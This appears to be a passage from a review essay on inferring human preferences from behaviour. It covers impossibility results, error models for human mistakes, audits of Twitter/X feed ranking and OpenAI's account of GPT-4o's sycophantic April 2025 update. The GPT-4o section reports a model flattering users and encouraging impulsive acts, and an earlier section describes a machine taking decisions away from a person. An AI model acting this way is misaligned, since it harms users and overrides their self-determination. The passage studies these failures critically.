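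Armstrong and Mindermann call the top three pairs degenerate because each copies the observed behaviour into the planner or the reward. The person who wants salad but gives in on Fridays is much more familiar. Reversing both that person's reward and their planner produces someone who wants cake every day but manages to choose it only on Fridays. Reversing any pair this way leaves the behaviour unchanged in every environment, because the two changes of sign cancel out. Observing people in more varied situations therefore can't distinguish a pair from its reverse.

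The Boltzmann model has the same weakness if the observer doesn't know whether beta is positive. The earlier odds of 403 to 1 in favour of salad assumed that beta was 1. If beta is −1, so that the person tends to choose the worse option, the same ten lunches favour cake by 403 to 1. An observer who starts with no opinion about the dishes, and gives beta = 1 a probability of 99% and beta = −1 a probability of 1%, would favour salad by only about 79 to 1 after the ten lunches. More lunches at the same rate would raise the odds towards 99 to 1 but never past it, because the observer started with 99 to 1 confidence that the person chooses sensibly and the lunches provide no evidence about that.

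### Why simplicity does not remove the wrong answers

If someone orders salad, the explanation that they hate it and reliably pick the worse dish sounds needlessly complicated. When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that principle would work here.

The complexity of a planner-reward pair can be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. If a pair explains the behaviour π, a program that outputs the pair needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, to produce π. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than π, because a program for π needs only a few more instructions to express "follow π and ignore the reward" or "give a reward of 1 for doing what π does". They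 are therefore among the simplest explanations available. Reversing the true pair takes only two changes of sign, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the degenerate pairs can also run quickly. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them, such as one in which a person follows a habit on some days of the week and maximises a made-up reward on the others.

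The argument holds only for a reasonable programming language. In a rigged one, the symbol "0" could stand for the true pair, making it the simplest of all. In a reasonable language, operations such as reversing a sign take little code, so the pairs differ in length by at most a small constant. They need not be equally simple, however. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But that factor is fixed in advance, depends on the language as well as the pair, and may favour the wrong pair, so an assistant that relied on it would put someone's welfare at risk.

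Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture. A sensible account of a person has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This detail makes the true pair complex, but it doesn't show that a simpler program could produce the same behaviour. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward, describing them may be the shortest way to describe what the person does. The degenerate pairs would then be longer than the true one, but by no more than the small constant, and the reversed version of the true pair would still be almost as short.

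*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that a physicist could use either of two versions of general relativity that always make identical predictions. An assistant can't treat preferences this way, because it acts on them, and the two versions of the cake eater lead it to order opposite lunches. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction between predicting people and satisfying their preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating people as having beliefs and desires because this helps to predict what they will do. But preferences that predict someone's behaviour well may not be the right ones to satisfy.

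### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF, makes a similar argument without the mathematics in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a researcher with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The researcher must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" version because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it far from solved.

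An assistant that only has to match the person needs only the table, where it can look up what the person would do and copy it. To do better than the person, it has to depart from the table somewhere, so it needs to know which entries are mistakes. In ordinary machine learning, researchers choose between models by checking which predicts better. That test can't show whether the Friday cake was a lapse or a well-earned treat, because both explanations predict it equally well. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" of IRL when the aim is to outperform people.

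He also doubts that anyone could write down a good enough model of human error. He thinks people are not just rational agents with a little randomness added, and that describing all their imperfections could be as hard as describing all their behaviour. There is also no obvious neutral standard for what counts as a mistake. If a scientist asked what the human brain is optimising, the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, and few people want an assistant to pursue that for them.

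This makes the problem different from most in machine learning, which tend to shrink with better models and more data. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and imitate experts. Such systems would come closer to having the table, but someone would still have to say what counts as a mistake.

### How people read one another

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. For example, when a stranger trips on the stairs, everyone assumes that he didn't want to fall, even if they know nothing about his past behaviour. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people can't have learned all these assumptions from observation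 alone.

A poker hand shows how much conclusions about what someone wants depend on the assumptions made. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat it only if he holds one particular pair of tens. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the player with the better hand wins the money. If she wants to win, she has presumably calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. But she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she has presumably taken his confidence as a sign that he does hold them. Her two possible rewards are exact opposites, as in the reversed pair, and both fit what she did.

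An observer could watch how Alice plays when she already knows Bob's cards. That would probably settle the matter for a human observer, but only because people assume that Alice isn't perversely trying to lose on those occasions too. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how she reaches her decision. If her reasoning depends on the odds of the cards, she wants the money, and if it depends on Bob's manner, she wants Bob. This would be easy to check in a computer program with clearly labelled variables, but with a brain, the observer would first have to find out what each part of the process represents.

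People's assumptions also differ more than everyday life suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another experiment, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Economists have faced the same difficulty. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* critically examines a proposal, popular among behavioural economists, to recover people's true preferences by "purifying" their inconsistent choices. Purification requires a standard for deciding which of two inconsistent choices was the error.

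### How much an observer has to assume

The theorem leaves open whether a few modest assumptions would be enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope they would. For example, hardly anyone would object to assuming that beta is positive, and with that assumption the ten lunches are again good evidence that the person prefers salad on the whole. A designer could also rule out the possibility that the person wants nothing, or that their reward is for doing exactly what they already do.

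These assumptions don't settle whether the Friday cake is a lapse or a treat, because people who usually choose well have both lapses and treats. To decide, a designer needs a more specific assumption, such as that people choose worse when they are tired. Psychology could supply many assumptions of this kind, and researchers can test particular error models on data. But the more specific an assumption is, the more room reasonable people have to reject it.

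Asking the person about the cake doesn't by itself get around the theorem, because a complete policy includes everything the person would say, and an indifferent planner could produce the words "I regret the cake" as easily as it produced the lunch. Asking helps if the designer assumes that what people say about their choices, at least after some thought, is better evidence of what they want than the choices themselves. That seems a modest assumption. But people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions, so the designer also has to decide which answers to trust. One proposal defines a person's values as the conclusions they would reach through guided deliberation, which avoids dividing behaviour into aims and mistakes.

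### Narrow tasks and disasters

For many purposes, a rough error model is good enough. Christiano agrees that inference works in narrow domains where people behave more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another, where an ordinary misjudgement of the driver's tastes leads at worst to a slightly annoying route. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong, so "roughly right" can be defined precisely. Christiano doubts that inference will extend to designing a city or running a company, where decisions affect many parts of life at once and people's own choices are a poor guide to what would be best.

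An AI system may not need to know everything people want, only enough to avoid a catastrophe. It could be wrong about someone's taste in lunches or cities and still know that they don't want to be killed or locked up. Almost everything people do supports this, from looking before they cross the road to locking their doors at night. The system still has to assume that people are not systematically trying to get themselves killed, but that is a very safe assumption. A short list of such preferences would be much easier to infer than a complete reward function.

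A short list works better as a set of limits than as a goal. Even with those limits, a machine with an ambitious goal could ruin whatever the list left out, as in Russell's carbon dioxide example. The list would therefore have to restrain a system whose task was already moderate.

It would also have to include people's wish to run their own lives, which Armstrong and Mindermann show is easy to leave out. They consider a machine that knows a person's reward function and can override the person's choices. If the person is less than fully rational, the machine can always score higher by taking over, because it would correct the choices the person gets wrong. In the Friday cake example, it would do best to take the decision away from the person. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the mathematics of planners and rewards does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination, so nothing in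 it counts against taking over. A designer who wants people to keep control of such decisions has to add that requirement.

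## Learning how people make mistakes

Behaviour alone fits any reward function, so an observer has to assume something about how people make mistakes. The Boltzmann choice model treats mistakes as random, but many are predictable. People give in to temptation, walk to cafés that have closed and underestimate how long a paper will take to write. Researchers have written error models for such mistakes by hand and have tried to learn them from data. They have also worked out how much damage a wrong error model can do. Most of their tests use simulated people so that they can check the inferred preferences against the true ones.

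### The long way round the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an error model that allows for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means more impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now, and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but on day 30 takes the $100.

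Their simulated people walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose doughnuts give 10 and then −6, while a vegetarian café gives 2 and then 10, for totals of 4 and 12. With k = 1, a person who starts four steps from the doughnuts and six from the café values the doughnuts at 1.00 and the café at 1.54, and so sets off for the café. If the route passes the doughnut shop, the person at its door values the doughnuts at 7 and the café, two steps further on, at only 3.17.

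Alice, whom economists would call naive, heads for the café without foreseeing that the doughnut shop on the way will tempt her, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she predicts her own weakness and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The Boltzmann model can explain these walks only as carelessness, since Alice passes up a nearer branch of the same doughnut chain and Beth walks further than she needs to. With an error model that includes temptation, an observer can learn about their preferences from both walks. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives another case in which a bias helps the observer. A rational person stays away from a dangerous hole whichever of the two rewards beyond it is larger, but an over-optimistic person takes the risk and so shows which reward they want.

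Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer several things about the walker together: their rewards, their beliefs about which places are open, the value of k, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how random their choices are. If Alice is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, since she set off for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut shop. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known that it was closed. The method gives each explanation of her walk a probability.

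In one example, a simulated person eats at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour to reach the café. Counting the visits suggests that the person prefers doughnuts. The model with temptation gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, while a version without it treats the detour as noise and favours doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the walker knew which places were open, and showed them earlier trips suggesting a preference for the café. These people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the walks. Another 71 people saw only one walk and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and these were also the model's top three explanations.

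Fifty people then judged the three trips, and 54% said that the walker preferred the café. This is close to the model's 59%, but the two numbers measure different things, since a near-even split could come from people who were each sure of their answer. With a margin of error of 7 points either way, the result is also consistent with an even split. Still, nearly all of them would have said doughnuts if they had simply counted meals. Agreement with human observers is a limited test because observers may share a mistake, and Evans and colleagues call for other ways to check such methods.

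### Learning the mistakes from data

Anyone who writes an error model by hand has to know which mistakes to include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer whose error model includes only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

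Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how a person plans, including the person's biases. They trained a neural network, structured like a standard planning algorithm, to plan as the person does. They then worked backwards through the network to find the reward that would produce the person's behaviour.

To get round the impossibility theorem, the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. Under the second assumption, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

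Experimenters can sometimes design a study so that they know exactly what participants want. In an interview with Shah, the podcast host Daniel Filan mentions studies that pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so under standard decision theory they are worth exactly twice as much as one.

The tests used twelve simulated people on grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. One was optimal, and five were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The other six were copies of these that also made random Boltzmann errors. To score each method, the researchers had a perfect planner pursue the inferred reward and measured what percentage of the available true reward it collected. Averaging their results within each group gives these scores:

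| Method | People without random errors | People with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect choice | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann choice | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learning from some known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learning from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network, learning without either | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, no learning of biases | 96 | 48 | 72 |

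Learning did better on average than either standard assumption, mainly because it worked whether or not people made random errors. A designer who already knew whether people made random errors could have chosen the better standard assumption and done almost as well. The large exception was people who were both prone to temptation and made random errors. For them, learning from known rewards scored about 99, against 75 to 77 for the Boltzmann assumption. For overconfident people, however, the same method did worse than the near-optimal start, for no obvious reason.

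Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network to plan "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases. This is true for people who made no random errors, on whom the exact planner scored 96 even though it took no account of their biases. But the exact planner scored only 9 on the person who was optimal apart from Boltzmann errors, so the conclusion doesn't hold across all twelve people.

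In the interview, Shah says that learning the biases helped only a little, and that the Boltzmann model is a reasonable default because it makes better actions more likely and rules none out. But it treats a systematic mistake as something the person wanted. Filan objects that people can eat cake and still care about living long, which they show by wearing seatbelts. Shah replies that a system that took all their choices as optimal would conclude that they mind violent accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

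*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the planning problem by training a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. The network learns from examples in which the reward is known, and it scores close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. However, the method works only if new behaviour comes from the same mix of people and tasks as the examples. It therefore requires someone to know what people wanted in comparable cases, which is easy to arrange in a simulated grid but much harder for a decision about a career.

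### Good predictions, wrong preferences

In Shah and colleagues' experiment, choosing the model that predicted best would have produced one of the worst rewards. When the simulated person was optimal, the network trained without either extra assumption predicted 72% of the person's moves on new grids, more than any other method, but its inferred reward was worth only 3% of the maximum. The exact planner's reward was worth 98%, although it predicted 26% of moves, partly because several moves are often equally good.

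In an essay on wrong models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe how the same thing can happen with real people. An observer who is wrong about someone's options may conclude that they dislike something they never had the chance to choose. An observer who is wrong about what someone knows may conclude that a person who walked to a closed café wanted a walk, or that a person who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it.

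Long-term plans are especially easy to misread. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the plan works would bring it below 99%. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the first model wrongly predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work. Such plans are also hard to see in online records, which may show a student reading course notes but not the exam or the job that followed.

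Delay can be just as misleading. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person who has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that allows only for random errors assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort, so an assistant using this model might cancel it. When she finally does the task, the model treats her behaviour on all nine days as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task.

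Watching people in more situations would correct some of these errors, but not all. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations. People reject this theory because they know something about addiction, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this knowledge can easily be turned into a formal assumption.

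### How wrong an error model can be

Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a nearly correct model of people's errors may not give a nearly correct reward. When actions vary continuously, for any error model and any record of choices, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half its maximum possible value.

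Hong and colleagues give an example similar to a person setting a dial between 0 and 1. An observer wants to know whether the person likes high or low settings, and assumes the person chooses according to a Boltzmann model. The person actually likes low settings but greatly overvalues one tiny range at the very top. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely differs from the model. But if the only recorded choice falls inside that range, the observer concludes that the person likes high settings. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the choices that the observer happens to record.

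They also give a condition under which the damage stays in proportion. Let D measure how much the person's choices differ from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person meets. (D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.) Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where c is larger when the choice probabilities depend more sharply on the reward. Halving D therefore halves the upper limit on the squared error. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make that action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Many ordinary biases seem to satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues found a simple grid that doesn't, where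 going up is best if the reward is below 4 or above 6, and not in between.

The guarantee has limits even when the condition holds. For people with false beliefs about what their actions do, Hong and colleagues prove that D is at most proportional to the size of the false belief, but the multiplier includes 1/(1 − gamma)². At the discount of 0.98 used in their grids, this factor is 2,500, so the guarantee is weak for people who plan far ahead. The result also assumes that only one reward fits the person's behaviour. It limits only the error in the reward, so a machine that pursues a slightly wrong reward in a new environment could still do badly.

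In simulations of people who were short-sighted, held false beliefs or were still learning the task, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then collected data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled games and used it as a stand-in for a human player. They then tried a series of error models, from a nearly perfect pilot to an exact copy of the stand-in. Their estimate of the pad's location improved as the model came closer to the stand-in.

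This is encouraging, but the task had only one unknown, the position of the pad, and each new error model mixed in more of the right answer. In practice, a researcher might correct one bias but not another that it had been cancelling out. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a proof that the Boltzmann model reliably leads to the best behaviour only if people choose the best action more often than any other. For example, someone who prefers salad but gives in to cake every Friday does not meet this condition on Fridays.

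### People who are still finding out what they like

Most error models describe someone whose way of choosing stays the same. But a person with a new film subscription may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences while that person is still learning them. They prove theorems and report no experiments on people.

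The first assumption is only that the viewer has "no regret", meaning that the average enjoyment lost by not always choosing the best genre shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by guessing that the latest choice is the best one, but can't work out how much the viewer likes the other genres. Someone who watches a thriller every night may dislike all other genres or enjoy every genre equally, and would have no regret either way.

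The observer can learn more from a viewer who makes Boltzmann errors while their estimates of their own tastes gradually become accurate. The observer takes the logarithm of how often the viewer has chosen each genre and divides it by beta, as in the calculation that put salad 1.39 ahead of cake. The viewer's early experiments distort the result less as choices accumulate. If the viewer learns quickly enough, the observer's average error falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices, so four times as many choices roughly halve it. The observer has to know beta, and the guarantee is weaker when the viewer rarely chooses some genres.

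Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people may never estimate their own rewards perfectly, as this kind of learner eventually does. The theory also assumes that the viewer is discovering fixed tastes, so it doesn't cover someone who comes to like thrillers because they watch so many.

### Attention and rules of thumb

Some recent work starts from what psychologists know about how people decide. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who can attend to only a few things at once. A driver from southern California might ignore ice on the road, and an ordinary IRL method could wrongly infer that the driver is willing to take risks. In this paper, the researchers already know what the driver wants and infer the bias from the driving.

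One test of this approach used 1,000 simulated drivers, each with 125 short drives. Hitting a traffic cone carried a small penalty, and hitting a parked car carried one ten times as large. The method estimated a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The larger penalty makes almost any driver attend to parked cars, so a tendency to ignore them rarely shows. The biases that could do most harm may therefore be the hardest to find in ordinary behaviour. A further test used real traffic scenes, but the drivers were still simulated.

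*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, using choices from two studies with 15 and 40 participants. The model learns how each participant simplifies each fact about a patient, for example by noting only whether the patient has any dependants, and then combines the simplified facts into a choice. It predicted 90% of choices in both studies. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted facts without simplifying them, predicted 90% and 89%.

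The model's advantage is what a reader can learn from it. For one participant, having one dependant rather than none mattered far more than having two rather than one, and the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants. Cousins and colleagues confirmed that their method can recover such rules by testing it on simulated people whose rules they had written themselves. They could not check the real participants' rules this way, and logistic regression and their model were nearly equal in accuracy, which gives little reason to think that one account is truer than the other.

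Even a correct account of how the participant decides would not establish what the participant values. A participant who ignores a second dependant may be taking a shortcut they would regret, or may have concluded after reflection that it matters whether someone has dependants, but not how many. But the rule is simple enough that a researcher could show it to the participant and ask which explanation is right.

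## What clicks, reactions and everyday use reveal

Social media companies have run the largest trial of learning from behaviour. Their software chooses what each person sees by predicting what that person will click on, watch or reply to. Chatbot developers have begun to learn from their users in similar ways, using thumbs-up ratings and other data from everyday use.

### How a feed scores a post

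In 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish the formula behind its feed, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains. For each post, trained models predict the probabilities of various user actions, such as a like or a reply. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

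The weights in the list that Social Media Today published were 13.5 for a reply, 10 for opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5, or 0.235. A political insult that the user has a 2% chance of liking and a 4% chance of replying to scores 0.55. The insult therefore ranks above the photo, even though the user is ten times as likely to like the photo.

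The formula is a crude form of preference inference. Its error model is the assumption that people engage with what they want to see, so it gives an angry reply as much weight as a grateful one, however accurate the predictions are.

X has since changed the system, though it still relies on users' behaviour. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) describes code that X released in January 2026, in which an AI model replaces hand-written rules and scores posts entirely from the user's past interactions. The model scores posts likely to get positive reactions, such as likes, higher than posts likely to get the author blocked.

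### A bowl of crisps

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model each social media user as having an impulsive side, "system 1", which reaches for the next item, and a considered side, "system 2", which looks ahead and judges whether staying is worthwhile. They introduce the model with a party guest who has finished a bowl of crisps. The host wonders whether to refill it, because the guest may want more or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else. The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading users and not from selling advertisements.

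A user scrolls through one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to the considered side, as long as it is still interested, and costs W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the considered side stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave, but each item has a probability p of drawing the impulsive side on to the next one. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p "moreishness". The average number of items per visit, T, and the average value of a visit, S, are

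T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wanted, and the second covers the part after they would rather have left. If S would be negative, the considered side keeps the user away altogether. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
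|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

A platform that kept making its content more moreish would see visits lengthen until users suddenly quit. Longer visits can also mean that users are getting more value. If p stayed at 0 and the content held people's considered interest until they had viewed 14 items, a visit would be worth 7. The platform sees 14 items in both cases, so it cannot tell from the length of the visit whether it was worth 1 or 7.

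Moreish content is often more enjoyable too. If v in this example also rises by 0.4 for each unit of p, the value of a visit climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when visits are nearly 19 items long. Higher engagement then indicates a more valuable visit only up to the peak, and the platform doesn't know where the peak is.

Whether users come back is better evidence than how long they stay, because their considered side decides whether to return. But in this model, that evidence reveals a problem only when users leave. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the considered side's preferences as the person's real ones. Many people would accept this normative assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can learn assumptions of this kind from behaviour alone.

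### What Twitter's ranking added

Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, who had helped develop the theory of reward-rational choice, later tested whether Twitter's feed gave people what they said they wanted. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow. Users saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

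The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers usually vary. Tweets that the ranking chose expressed 0.47 SD more anger, and 0.75 SD more among political tweets. They were also 0.24 SD more partisan and 0.24 SD more hostile to the other side. Readers felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents after reading them, though only in answers they gave straight after each tweet. A separate study of Facebook and Instagram, which followed people for up to three months, found that the ranking had no significant effect on such feelings.

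Users wanted the ranking's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the ranking's choices, by 0.06 SD. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The audit suggests that this extra time was weak evidence that people were seeing more of what they wanted, and that it was misleading for politics. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone.

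### Likes, replies and values on X

A second audit compared the feed with people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model trained on human labels identified which of these values each post expressed. The researchers could then see which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

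They compared rankings of the values using a correlation that runs from 1, for the same order, to −1, for the reverse order. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the posts from accounts they followed, so they had mostly chosen accounts that suited them. The correlation with the values that the algorithm promoted was −0.15. This mismatch was mainly among Democrats, whose correlation was −0.23. For Republicans it was −0.04, and 0.04 in a replication.

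People's own reactions may explain this. The posts they liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but the published formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike, and the algorithm treats their replies as interest and shows them more such posts.

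That explanation fits the data, but nobody has yet tested it by experiment. The 961 reactions came from just 149 people and would include only about 65 replies. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper in stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, whereas the participants' likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

If the explanation is right, the problem is how the platform interprets replies. A designer could give replies less weight, or train a model to distinguish quarrels from conversations, and still learn entirely from what people do. Likes and reposts, which people use to endorse a post or pass it on, seem to be much better evidence of their values.

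A feed may also change the people it learns from. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. A platform that fits its model to clicks from the end of such a period is partly measuring its own influence. This makes Russell's worry about algorithms that alter people's preferences more concrete, although the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm changed opinions because this made clicks easier to predict.

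### Feeds built from what people ask for

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by users' answers. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

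Ranking by stated preferences may therefore give people more political content they already agree with. This part of the study was exploratory. There were also only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to keep. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents, without increasing readers' exposure to their own side.

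Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found less sign of this problem among 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources, but reacted about equally often to reliable and unreliable ones. Later, each participant arranged posts from a set of 15 for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds put trustworthy sources first and had about as much political variety as a feed ranked by engagement.

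The differences in design could explain why the two studies disagree. Kim and his co-authors chose the 15 posts to cover a range of political views, so variety was easy to get. Their participants were also choosing for someone else, and people may be keener on balanced news for others than for themselves. The study can't show how common the gap between wishes and behaviour is, because the researchers kept only people who had such a gap, although they dropped just four people for not having one.

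People can also set general priorities instead of judging posts one by one. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built controls that let users weight the values they wanted their feed to express. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users produced feeds that reflected those values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update is the best-documented case of a chatbot going wrong after learning from its users' reactions. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear even when it is untrue or bad for them, and models can learn it from paid evaluators as well as from users. Besides flattering people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

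OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased it further because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

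Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody in the hands-on testing identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

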